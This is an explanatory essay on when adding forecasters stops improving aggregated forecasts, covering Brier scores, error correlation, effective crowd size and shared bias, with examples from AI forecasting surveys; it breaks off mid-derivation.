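# When Adding More Forecasters Stops Helping on Questions That Need Specialist Knowledge

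## How crowds of forecasters work and how they are scored

Forecast aggregation combines many people's predictions about one event into a single prediction, usually by averaging them. The combined forecast tends to be more accurate than a typical individual forecast, an effect called the wisdom of the crowd. Francis Galton described it in 1907, using fairgoers' guesses at the weight of an ox. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) gives the conditions that go back to Galton: individual judgments should be largely unbiased, and people should make them independently.

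Real crowds rarely meet either condition fully, because people read the same news, talk to each other and lean the same way. So each extra forecaster tends to add less than the last, and past some crowd size another forecaster may add nothing or even make the forecast worse. How soon that happens probably depends on the question. It seems it could happen early on questions that need specialist knowledge, including technical questions about AI.

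### From many forecasts to one

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 100%, that something will happen, such as a company releasing a product before the end of the year. A numerical forecast is an estimate of a quantity or a date. A single estimate doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is, so surveys often ask for a range as well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey that puts questions about AI to 339 experts, to forecasters with strong track records and to members of the public. For many quantities, participants give a median, a 25th percentile (the forecaster sees a one-in-four chance that the truth falls below it) and a 75th percentile.

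The two usual ways to combine forecasts are the mean and the median. Suppose five people predict next year's top score on a test of AI systems and answer 30, 35, 40, 45 and 100%. The mean is 50%, because the last answer pulls it up. The median, the middle answer, is 40%, and it would still be 40% if the last person had said 46%. The median therefore limits the effect of typing errors and wild guesses, but it also limits the effect of an extreme forecast from someone with better information, such as the only forecaster who has seen the new system run.

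Murphy and colleagues report that researchers have developed many cleverer ways to combine forecasts, but that a simple median still does quite well across contexts. They use the mean instead when participants divide 100% among several scenarios, because the medians might not add up to 100%.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. Here are five forecasters on one yes/no question:

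| Forecaster | Probability of Yes | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| B | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| C | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| D | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| E | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Average of the five scores | | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Score of the average forecast | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The average forecast beats the average forecaster by 0.06 whichever way the question turns out. This is no accident of the numbers. For any set of $n$ forecasts $p_i$ with mean $\bar p$, and any outcome $o$,

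$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - o)^2 = (\bar p - o)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2.$$

The left side is the forecasters' average score. The first term on the right is the score of the average forecast, and the last term is the spread of the forecasts around their mean, which is 0.06 in the example. Spread cannot be negative, so the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, and the two scores are equal only when all the forecasts are the same.

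Some individuals still beat the average forecast. A and B do better if the answer is Yes, and D and E do better if it is No, but it is hard to know beforehand which of them to listen to. The equation also doesn't imply that a bigger crowd is better. Suppose a sixth person says 20% and the answer is Yes. The mean drops to 53% and its score worsens from 0.16 to 0.22. The six-person crowd is still "wise" in the usual sense, because it beats its average member, who now scores 0.29. But it does worse than the five-person crowd did. Showing that crowds beat individuals therefore doesn't show whether the last hundred people in a crowd improved its forecast.

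The median forecast can score worse than the forecasters do on average. If three people say 90%, two say 10% and the answer is No, the median's Brier score is 0.81, while the forecasters' average score is 0.49 (lower is better).

The other common measure for probabilities is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher is better and 0 is perfect. A forecast of 60% on a question that resolves Yes scores ln 0.6, or about −0.51. The log score differs most from the Brier score on overconfident forecasts. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. If the event happens, the 99.9% forecast scores less than 0.01 higher. If it doesn't, the 99% forecast scores −4.6 and the 99.9% forecast −6.9, while their Brier scores are nearly the same (0.980 and 0.998). So a crowd that is occasionally nearly certain and wrong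 can look fine on the Brier score but bad on the log score.

Both measures are proper, which means that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. Metaculus illustrates the problem with improper scores using the question of whether a fair die will land on six. If the score were the probability given to the right answer, a forecaster who honestly said 17% would score 0.72 on average, while one who dishonestly said 5% would score 0.80. Averaging exaggerated forecasts like these would not give the average of what the forecasters believe.

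For numerical forecasts, the corresponding measure is mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecasts and true values, and the same equation holds.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose the top score on an AI benchmark, a standard set of test problems, ends the year at 40%. One crowd of five had predicted 32, 36, 40, 44 and 48. Their errors cancel, so the mean forecast is exactly right. A second crowd had predicted 22, 26, 30, 34 and 38. These forecasts are just as spread out, but all of them are too low, so their mean misses by 10 points. Averaging still helps the second crowd, because its members' squared errors average 132 while the squared error of their mean forecast is 100. Adding thousands of members would leave that error near 100 if the new forecasts are also about 10 points too low on average.

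That remaining 10 points is shared error. No one can detect it from the forecasts before the outcome is known, because both crowds have the same spread, and a wide range of opinion doesn't prove that the middle of the range is accurate. Metaculus explains that crowds work because individual biases balance out, provided the whole group is not biased in the same way.

LEAP has a small example of how a shared error can enter forecasts. One question asked what share of US work hours would involve people using generative AI. The survey showed every respondent a starting value of 2%, taken from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range whose midpoint, Murphy and colleagues note, is 4.1%. It is hard to know whether the low figure pulled the forecasts down, but if it did, it affected all of them, and recruiting more respondents would not have helped.

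Most crowds fall between the two in the example, with errors that are partly separate and partly shared. The error correlation, ρ, measures how closely two forecasters' errors move together, and the effect of adding forecasters depends on it.

### Who the forecasters are

A domain expert is someone with professional knowledge of the subject, whether or not they have ever made a scored forecast. The boundary is loose for AI. Murphy and colleagues recruited computer scientists who work on AI, economists who study it, and people in the AI industry and AI policy, aiming for prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. An economist and an engineer at an AI company both count as experts here, though they would know quite different things about next year's models.

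A generalist forecaster works across many subjects without special knowledge of the one in question. The best known are the superforecasters, who emerged from the ACE (Aggregative Contingent Estimation) tournament, sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports that the data from the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, covers 498 closed questions on politics, economics and security. Forecasters in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year became superforecasters. Most superforecasters earned the title this way. The rest came through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site run by the company Good Judgment. According to the company, the site's best performers can compete to join the professional group.

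The ACE questions were mostly geopolitical, so a superforecaster's record shows skill at a different kind of question from those about AI. From the second year, the superforecasters also worked together in exclusive teams, as *Partial Information Framework* (2015) describes. Some of their advantage may therefore come from the teams rather than the individuals.

ACE scores use Brier's original formula, as Kokotajlo (2019) explains in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. This formula adds the squared errors for Yes and for No, so every score on a yes/no question is twice what the simpler formula gives, such as 0.32 instead of 0.16.

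Many of the larger crowds come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can sign up and forecast on questions with written rules for deciding the answer. The site combines the forecasts into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. When a question opens, Metaculus hides this figure for a while so the earliest forecasts don't anchor the later ones. Once users can see it, their forecasts are no longer independent in Galton's sense.

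Participants in a prediction market, such as Kalshi, buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 60 cents implies a probability of roughly 60%. A confident insider can bet more than a casual visitor and so have more influence on the price, whereas on Metaculus their forecasts weigh about the same if made on the same day. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists several weaknesses of markets that bear on AI, including that distant questions tie up bettors' money for years and that a rich participant can move the price where few people trade.

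### Questions that need specialist knowledge

A question needs specialist knowledge when a careful newspaper reader would not have, or would not know how to interpret, the facts that should most affect the forecast. Questions about AI benchmarks are an obvious example. LEAP asked participants to forecast the highest score that any AI model would reach on FrontierMath by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems, most of which take experts hours or days. The best score in April 2025 was 19%. Participants also learned that a slightly older model, o3-mini, had solved 15.6% of the easiest group of problems and 5.8% of the hardest.

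Anyone can extend the trend in past scores, but judging whether the trend will change takes more knowledge. A forecaster has to work out why the models failed the problems they did, whether the next training method is likely to fix that, and how much computing power the companies will use on a test run. The question's wording also has technical parts, since the organisers may adjust the result if there is evidence that test material got into a model's training data.

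A model release is a different case because nothing in the question is technical. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) drew 1,229 forecasters. OpenAI announced the model on 7 August 2025, and the crowd's final median was 14 August. That one-week miss reveals little about what the crowd knew in 2023, because the final forecast came after more than two years of revisions. Only a small number of OpenAI's employees knew the facts that decided the date (how training went, what the internal tests found, when managers felt ready), so a specialist at a university was nearly as much an outsider as anyone else. Crowd size didn't indicate difficulty either. A similar question about GPT-6 had 16 forecasters at one point, according to Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025).

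Both questions are a hard test for crowds. If ten people in a crowd of a thousand hold the relevant facts, they get 1% of the weight in the mean and barely affect the median. The other 990 don't forecast independently, because they study the same leaderboards and company announcements. LEAP's survey gave everyone the same 19% figure and the same links. This is good practice because it spares people from guessing at basic facts, but it also gives them all the same starting point.

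Some of the facts are not public. Sarma and colleagues point out that a new capability probably exists first inside the company that built it, and that the company may keep it there for some time for legal or strategic reasons. Public information also goes out of date quickly. By their count, four leading laboratories released major models within 25 days in late 2025.

Still, most technical questions have parts that don't require specialist knowledge. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP. He was forecasting whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a prize. Mayland looked up the rules of the institute that awards the prizes, which took patience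 but no mathematics, and found that it waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. That nearly ruled out 2027, and he gave it 2%.

Mayland gave 40% for 2030, influenced most by a public remark from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland, a generalist, was relying on an insider's knowledge. This is often the only way private information reaches a crowd, but it can also spread one person's optimism to everybody at once. Mayland pointed out that people who never saw the remark would probably approach the question quite differently.

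The size of a crowd is, by itself, a poor guide to how much the crowd knows. Anyone assembling one needs to know how fast the gains from extra forecasters shrink, what limits how far the crowd's error can fall, and who should be included.

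## The mathematics of averaging forecasts that share errors

Averaging forecasts reduces error much as spreading savings over several shares reduces risk. The second share removes a lot of risk and the twentieth removes little, but no number of shares protects the saver from a fall in the whole market. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2026) treats survey averages as portfolios in this sense.

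### The error of an average

Suppose $k$ forecasters predict the same quantity, and let $e_i$ be forecaster $i$'s error, the forecast minus the true value. For simplicity, assume that each forecaster's errors average to zero over many questions, that all forecasters are equally accurate, with average squared error $\sigma^2$ (the variance), and that any two forecasters' errors have the same correlation $\rho$. The average product of two different forecasters' errors (the covariance) is then $\rho\sigma^2$.

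The error of the average forecast is the average of the errors, so its mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE}(k) = E\left[\left(\frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_k}{k}\right)^2\right].$$

Multiplying out the square gives $k^2$ products. In $k$ of them a forecaster's error meets itself, and each of these averages $\sigma^2$. In the other $k(k-1)$ products the errors of two different forecasters meet, and each of these averages $\rho\sigma^2$. Therefore

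$$\text{MSE}(k) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\rho\right].$$

Four forecasters who each typically miss by 10 points have $\sigma^2 = 100$. If their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the squared error of their average is 25, a typical miss of 5 points. If their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5, the squared error is 62.5, a typical miss of 7.9 points.

The same formula in a different arrangement is more useful:

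$$\text{MSE}(k) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{k}.$$

The last term shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows, but $\rho\sigma^2$ doesn't depend on $k$, so the expected squared error can't fall below it. In the example this floor is 50, so the average of a million such forecasts would still typically miss by 7.1 points.

Diebold and colleagues show that when all forecasts have the same error variance and every pair has the same error correlation, equal weights are the best possible weights. No other weighting of the same forecasts can bring the error below the floor. Lowering the floor requires different forecasters, or the same forecasters with different information.

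This table gives the squared error of the average forecast as a share of one forecaster's squared error:

| Forecasters | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.280 | 0.600 | 0.840 |
| 10 | 0.190 | 0.550 | 0.820 |
| 30 | 0.130 | 0.517 | 0.807 |
| 100 | 0.109 | 0.505 | 0.802 |
| Floor | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.800 |

Five forecasters with ρ = 0.1 do far better than a hundred with ρ = 0.5. The gains from averaging also look larger in squared error than in its square root, the typical miss. With ρ = 0.5, thirty forecasters cut the squared error nearly in half but the typical miss by only 28%.

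The gain from one more forecaster is the difference between two neighbouring crowd sizes:

$$\text{MSE}(k) - \text{MSE}(k+1) = (1-\rho)\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{k(k+1)}.$$

Averaging can remove at most $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$ of the error variance. Adding a second forecaster removes half of that. Five forecasters remove 80% of it, ten remove 90%, thirty remove 97% and a hundred remove 99%. These percentages are the same for every value of ρ, because the correlation affects only the total that averaging can remove.

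### What a crowd is worth in independent forecasters

Forecasters with unrelated errors would reach a squared error of $\sigma^2/n$ with $n$ people. Setting this equal to the formula for correlated forecasters and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of forecasters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

When the correlation between forecasters' errors is ρ = 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred to 1.98. As the crowd grows, this equivalent number rises toward a limit of $1/\rho$, which is 2 when ρ = 0.5, 1.25 when ρ = 0.8, and 10 when ρ = 0.1.

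Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, and they called the upper limits "remarkably low". They focused on errors with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, whereas Diebold and colleagues do not assume this in deriving their formula. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give Clemen and Winkler's formula for the equivalent number of independent sources, which is the expression above. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, reached a similar conclusion for experts who state probabilities, though in some cases the method gives only upper and lower limits for the equivalent number.

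An effective number of 2 means that the crowd's average is as accurate as the average of two equally good forecasters whose errors are uncorrelated. Such forecasters may be hard to find. Two members of the crowd would do worse, because at ρ = 0.5 they are worth only 1.33 independent forecasters.

The ρ in these formulas is the correlation between forecasters' errors, which differs from the correlation between their forecasts. Two perfect forecasters, for example, always agree but have no errors. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to estimate the number of pages it sold each year. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60. Robin Hogarth's 1978 formula, which Broomell and Budescu set beside Clemen and Winkler's, does use the correlation between estimates, but it measures accuracy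 differently, by how closely the group's mean follows the truth from case to case. By that formula, the thirteen are worth 1.59 people, and their mean's correlation with the truth is about 1.26 times a typical member's. Adding more similar people would raise this to at most 1.29.

### Forecasters who are not all alike

The assumption that forecasters are equally accurate and that every pair's errors are equally correlated is a simplification. Diebold and colleagues tested it on professional economists and rejected it. Among ten economists who forecast inflation throughout the 2010s, the least accurate had an error variance about three times the median.

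Their main theorem rescues the formula. Take any $N$ forecasters, with any variances and any correlations. Form every possible group of $k$ of them, work out the mean squared error of each group's average, and then average those results over all the groups. The answer is exactly

$$\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\rho\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{average covariance}}{\text{average variance}},$$

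where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance. The proof is a matter of counting. Each forecaster turns up in the same number of groups as every other forecaster, so only the average of the variances matters. Each pair also turns up equally often, so only the average of the covariances matters.

For example, in a crowd of three, Anna and Ben each have an error variance of 100, and Carl's is 400. The covariance is 50 between Anna and Ben, 20 between Anna and Carl, and 80 between Ben and Carl. The average variance is 200 and the average covariance is 50, so ρ is 50/200 = 0.25.

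| Group | Squared error of its average | Mean for that group size |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 | |
| Ben | 100 | |
| Carl | 400 | 200 |
| Anna and Ben | 75 | |
| Anna and Carl | 135 | |
| Ben and Carl | 165 | 125 |
| All three | 100 | 100 |

The formula correctly gives 200, 125 and 100 for one, two and three people, but it doesn't show that Anna and Ben alone do better (75) than all three together (100).

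When a study draws random groups from a crowd, combines each group's forecasts by taking the mean, and plots the squared error against group size, the curve can never turn upwards. The average covariance cannot be larger than the average variance, so ρ is at most 1 and the expected gain from one more randomly chosen person is never negative. The curve would fall even if half of the crowd were making the forecast worse. Its shape is also fixed beforehand, because the gain from the eleventh person is always $2/(10 \times 11)$, or 1.8%, of the gain from the second, whatever the subject and whoever the forecasters are. Diebold and colleagues conclude that five to ten economists give most of the benefit, but that range comes from this arithmetic. The data are needed only to estimate ρ, which they put at around 0.6 for inflation and 0.8 for economic growth.

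An average over all groups also doesn't show how much individual groups differ. Diebold and colleagues simulated 40 forecasters with identical skill and ρ = 0.5, over 160 periods, and drew 30,000 groups of each size. The best and worst small groups scored very differently, and because the forecasters were equally skilled, the differences came from luck. Anyone who picks a small group for its record has to rule out luck first.

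### A miss that everyone makes

So far nobody has leaned consistently high or low. Suppose instead that all the forecasters expect too little, by $b$ points on average, and that each also has a separate error of their own with variance $\sigma^2$. The average forecast keeps the whole of $b$, and its squared error is

$$\text{MSE}(k) = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

Suppose forecasters share an error of 20 points and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 25 points. These figures are invented, not taken from LEAP. One forecaster then has an expected squared error of 400 + 625 = 1,025. Averaging 30 forecasters lowers it to about 421, and averaging 339, the number of experts in LEAP, lowers it to about 402. The first 29 additional forecasters reduce the expected squared error by 604, and the next 309 reduce it by 19.

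Reducing the shared miss from 20 points to 19 lowers the floor on squared error from 400 to 361. The average of seventeen forecasters who share a 19-point miss has a squared error of about 398, so it beats the average of a crowd of any size that shares a 20-point miss. An organiser with money for another 300 respondents would probably do better to spend it on finding out why everyone's forecasts are too low, though doing that before the outcome is known is harder than recruiting.

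Using the median instead of the mean does not remove an error that all the forecasts share. If every forecast is 20 points lower than it would otherwise be, the median is 20 points lower too.

Bias and correlation are closely related. A crowd that is 20 points too low on one question and 20 points too high on the next is not biased on average, but its members' errors move together. Here ρ is the shared part of the squared error divided by the total, which is 400/1,025, or 0.39. Putting 0.39 into the earlier formula gives the same 421 and 402. The effective number of forecasters cannot exceed 1,025/400, or about 2.6.

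If the crowd is 20 points too low on every question, the outcome is just as bad, but the usual correlation coefficient doesn't show it because it subtracts each forecaster's average error first. A crowd can therefore have an error correlation of zero and still have a floor of 400 on its squared error. Diebold and colleagues' calculation from survey data avoids this problem by averaging the squares and products of the errors without subtracting anything. Two published values of ρ may not be comparable if they were calculated by different methods.

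### When a newcomer makes the average worse

In the example of Anna, Ben and Carl, adding Carl raised the squared error from 75 to 100. A simple test shows when this happens.

Let $M$ be the error of the current average of $n$ forecasters, and $V$ its average square. The newcomer's error has average square $s^2$, and its average product with $M$ is $c$. The new average gives $n$ parts to the old crowd and one part to the newcomer, so its squared error is

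$$\frac{n^2V + 2nc + s^2}{(n+1)^2}.$$

This is smaller than $V$ only if

$$2nc + s^2 < (2n+1)V.$$

Perrone and Cooper (1992), in *When Networks Disagree*, derived this condition for averaging neural networks that recognise handwritten characters. In one test on capital letters, performance stopped improving after six or eight networks, and they warned that adding poor networks after that could lower it. They suggested ranking the networks from best to worst and adding each in turn only if it meets the condition.

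Suppose the average of ten forecasters has a squared error of 0.25, and a newcomer has $s^2 = 1$ and $c = 0.25$. The newcomer's typical error is twice as large as the crowd's, and the correlation between the two errors is 0.5. The left side of the condition is $2 \times 10 \times 0.25 + 1 = 6$ and the right side is $21 \times 0.25 = 5.25$. Because the left side is larger, adding the newcomer raises the crowd's squared error from 0.25 to 0.256.

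The rise is small because the newcomer has only one vote in eleven. The error rises at all because $c$ equals $V$, so the newcomer makes the crowd's entire mistake and adds unrelated noise. Someone who looks up the crowd's forecast and then adjusts it arbitrarily is in this position. If the newcomer were just as inaccurate but their errors were unrelated to the crowd's ($c = 0$), the left side would be 1, and the squared error would fall to 0.215. With $c = 0$, the newcomer helps unless their squared error is more than 21 times the crowd's.

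The condition is easier to think about in this form:

$$s^2 - V < 2n(V - c).$$

The left side is how much worse the newcomer is than the crowd. On the right, $V - c$ measures how much of the crowd's error the newcomer doesn't share. In a large crowd $2n$ is large, so whether adding the newcomer helps depends almost entirely on whether $c$ is below $V$, and very little on the newcomer's own accuracy.

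One bad forecaster does little harm to an average, but many who share the same error can do a lot. Suppose ten specialists share an error of 5 points on a technical question, and non-specialists share an error of 20 points in the same direction because they don't know an important fact. Each forecaster also has an individual error, with a spread of 25 points.

| Crowd | Shared miss of the average | Squared error |
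|---|---|---|
| 10 specialists | 5.0 | 87.5 |
| 10 specialists and 1 other | 6.4 | 97.3 |
| 10 specialists and 10 others | 12.5 | 187.5 |
| 10 specialists and 990 others | 19.9 | 394.6 |

The crowd's error rises with the first person added to the ten specialists and keeps rising as more join. Yet someone who drew random groups from the full thousand would see the error fall from about 1,021 for one person to about 395 for everybody, and might well conclude that the last few hundred people had done no harm. They would almost certainly miss the specialists' error of 87.5, because a random group of ten is very unlikely to consist of the ten specialists.

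This example assumes that the specialists have an advantage. If they share an error of 30 points, perhaps because they all rely too heavily on the same theory, adding the outsiders improves the forecast. The same condition applies to both groups, whatever their credentials.

Equal weighting can also give a useful newcomer too little weight. Suppose a hundred forecasters each have squared error $\sigma^2$ and their errors have pairwise correlation ρ = 0.5, so their average has squared error $0.505\sigma^2$. Adding an equally accurate forecaster whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs lowers this to $0.495\sigma^2$ if everyone gets equal weight, and to $0.336\sigma^2$ if the newcomer gets about a third of the total weight. The larger weight works better because the average of the hundred is only as accurate as the average of 1.98 independent forecasters.

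The best weights are hard to find in practice because they depend on correlations that must be estimated from a limited record. Suppose two forecasters have typical misses of 10 and 11 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.90, the best weights are about 96% and 4%. If it is 0.98, they are 244% and −144%, and at 0.99 they are 378% and −278%. The negative weight makes mathematical sense, since the gap between two nearly identical forecasters reveals a little about the error they share, but a record of forty questions is too short to rely on it. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) explains geometrically why a correlated extra expert usually adds "very little", and shows that Clemen and Winkler's formula gives bizarre answers in extreme cases of this kind. Perrone and Cooper advise dropping near-duplicates for the same reason. This may partly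 explain why simple averages keep performing so well against weights that should beat them in theory.

### What makes a crowd wise

The word "wise" has a precise meaning in the work of Davis-Stober and colleagues, and it is a weaker one than most people would guess. A crowd is wise if a weighted combination of its members' judgments, such as the mean, is expected to be closer to the truth than one member picked at random. The pick need not give everybody the same chance. If member $i$, whose judgment is $x_i$, has probability $p_i$ of being the one picked, $w_i$ is that member's weight in the combination, and the truth is $\theta$, the requirement for squared error is

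$$E\left[\left(\sum_i w_i x_i - \theta\right)^2\right] < \sum_i p_i\, E\left[(x_i - \theta)^2\right].$$

When every member is equally likely to be picked and the combination is the mean, this is the earlier identity, in which the average forecast beats the average forecaster by a margin equal to the spread. The identity holds even if the members are biased or correlated, but a strongly correlated crowd has less spread and so a smaller margin.

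A chosen individual can beat the simple average if the person choosing has some idea who is good, but the chooser has to be very reliable. Suppose the average has a squared error of 400, one brilliant member has 300 and everyone else has 1,000. Choosing one member beats the average only if the chooser finds the brilliant one more than about 86% of the time. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that generally, even in biased and correlated crowds, an individual wins only if the selection is almost certain to land on a highly skilled judge. They also prove that some rule for combining the judgments, fixed beforehand, always makes the crowd wise, though it may not be the simple average.

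So a crowd can be wise in this sense and still be a poor choice. The thousand people in the table above had a squared error of 394.6, which is lower than the 25 + 625 = 650 of a single specialist among them. The crowd therefore beats any one specialist, even if the chooser can recognise specialists perfectly, but its squared error is more than four times that of the ten specialists' average forecast.

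Davis-Stober and colleagues also show that averaging works best when judgments are negatively correlated, rather than independent as is often assumed. Negative correlation means that one person tends to be too high when another is too low. If two forecasters each typically miss by 10 points, the expected squared error of their average is 50 when their errors are independent and 25 when ρ is −0.5. Strong negative correlation is possible only in pairs and small groups, because the members of a large crowd cannot all err in opposite directions from each other. The lowest correlation that every pair among $k$ people can share is $-1/(k-1)$, which is −0.5 for three people and −0.01 for 101.

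In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) studied nearly 10,000 sets of forecasts by professional economists, with about 37 forecasters in a typical set. The mean beat every individual in less than 2% of the sets and most individuals in less than 70%. In one case it did worse than about 85% of them. In simulations with unbiased forecasters, the mean beat most individuals nearly every time. The crowd's error also tended to be larger when the economists disagreed more, probably because both increase when a question is hard.

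They conclude that the crowd's advantage is too moderate to justify the fuss about its wisdom. The formula partly supports this view. The average of thirty equally good forecasters with ρ = 0.8 has a typical error only 10% smaller than a single forecaster's, so an ordinary member will be closer on many questions. But counting how often a member beats the average ignores the size of the errors. A randomly chosen economist who is slightly closer than the mean on four questions and wildly wrong on the fifth is a bad person to rely on, and using the mean protects against such large errors.

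### The extra difficulty with yes/no questions

On a yes/no question, someone who gives 70% to an event that really had a 70% chance has made no mistake, yet the forecast is 0.3 or 0.7 away from what happened. If $q$ is the true chance and $o$ the outcome, each forecaster's error has two parts:

$$p_i - o = (p_i - q) + (q - o).$$

The term $p_i - q$ is the forecaster's mistake. The term $q - o$ is the luck of the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), a paper on groups of AI forecasters, uses the common definition of error as forecast minus outcome. Under that definition, forecasters whose mistakes are unrelated still have strongly correlated errors.

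Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when their mistakes are independent, because the same luck in the outcome affects them all. Suppose every event has a true chance of 50% and forecasters are typically 10 points off, independently of one another. Their mistakes have a variance of 0.01 and the luck has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. For events with a 90% chance it is 0.90. Putting 0.96 into the effective-number formula gives a ceiling of 1.04, which suggests that a second forecaster is pointless. That is nearly right for the Brier score, which a hundred forecasters would improve only from 0.26 to 0.2501. But their average forecast would be about 1 point from the true probability instead of 10, which matters to anyone using it to make a decision.

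*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) uses the same fact to compare forecasters. A forecast's expected squared score is its squared distance from the true probability $q$ plus $q(1-q)$, which no forecaster can influence. Comparing two crowds on the same questions is therefore fair, because this term is the same for both. Comparing the error correlations of crowds that answered different questions is much less reliable.

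A recent comparison of AI models and people probably has this problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It compares these with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, taken from earlier research, and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". If the errors are gaps between a probability and a yes/no outcome, some of that correlation comes from the luck of the outcomes, and people answering the same questions would show a good deal of it too. The models may well share more mistakes than people do, but we can't tell how much more from these two sets of numbers.

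One way around the problem is to compare how often two forecasters are wrong together with how often you would expect this given the difficulty of the questions. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) does this with 6,608 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, on 497 questions. Before any correction, groups of three from the most accurate tenth of forecasters were all wrong together on 2.95% of questions, about twenty times the 0.15% that independent errors would produce. But some questions had surprising answers, which made good forecasters wrong at the same time. After adjusting for question difficulty and each person's accuracy, the paper finds much smaller effects. For example, members of the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as members of different teams.

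That correction understates how much error forecasters share. If they all misread a question because they relied on the same faulty news report, the question will look difficult, and the correction will remove their shared mistake along with the luck. The raw correlation overstates shared error, while the adjusted one captures only errors that some forecasters share and others don't.

The true chance $q$ depends on what information counts. In the summer of 2025, an outsider could reasonably have given 50% to OpenAI announcing GPT-5 within some particular fortnight. For an employee who knew the planned date, the chance was probably close to 0 or 1. What looks like bad luck to a crowd of outsiders is partly missing knowledge that one insider could supply. On such a question, the lowest error the crowd can reach depends on who belongs to it and how much weight the others give them.

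## Why forecasters make the same mistakes

Forecasters make similar errors mainly because they share much of their information. Palley (2016), in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, points out that forecasters may draw largely on the same data. If the leaderboard they all check for a FrontierMath question is missing a recent result, all their forecasts start too low. Some also ask the same AI models.

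People who have read different things may still reason the same way. Many forecasters begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often something happens, or they extend a trend in past results. Two people who extend the same trend get nearly the same answer, and both miss in the same direction if the trend breaks.

A group can do worse than its individual members when they all rely on the same sensible reference class. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked art professionals and laypeople to sort 90 twentieth-century artworks into price bands. Expensive works are rare, so it is reasonable to guess low for an unfamiliar painting. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each professional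 had already taken the rarity of expensive works into account, so the vote counted that fact repeatedly.

Copying a visible crowd forecast has a similar effect. Say five people forecast independently, each with a squared error of 1, so that their average has an error of 0.2. If 95 more people copy that average, the crowd of a hundred still has an error of 0.2, whereas a hundred independent forecasters would have reached 0.01. But each copier has an error of 0.2 instead of 1, so a website that ranks people by their own accuracy rewards copying. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* found the same problem in group decisions. Metaculus's records can help to check how much copying happens there.

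Sometimes nobody in the crowd knows the deciding fact, such as a planned release date. Everyone then makes much the same guess from public information, and no way of combining the guesses can help. In other cases a few people do know the fact, but the rest outnumber them.

### Ten specialists, ninety generalists and one public signal

A small model shows how much a crowd can lose when a few people know more than the rest. Everyone forecasts the same quantity and knows the same public signal $s$, such as an estimate from the published trend, whose error has variance 1. Each of ten specialists also has a private signal $t_j$, perhaps from testing AI models in their own laboratory. Its error has variance 1 too, and is unrelated to the error of any other signal. Because a specialist's two signals are equally reliable, the best forecast is halfway between them:

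$$f_j = \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}t_j.$$

Halving an error divides its variance by four, so each specialist's squared error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. Averaging the ten forecasts divides the private part by ten but leaves the public part alone:

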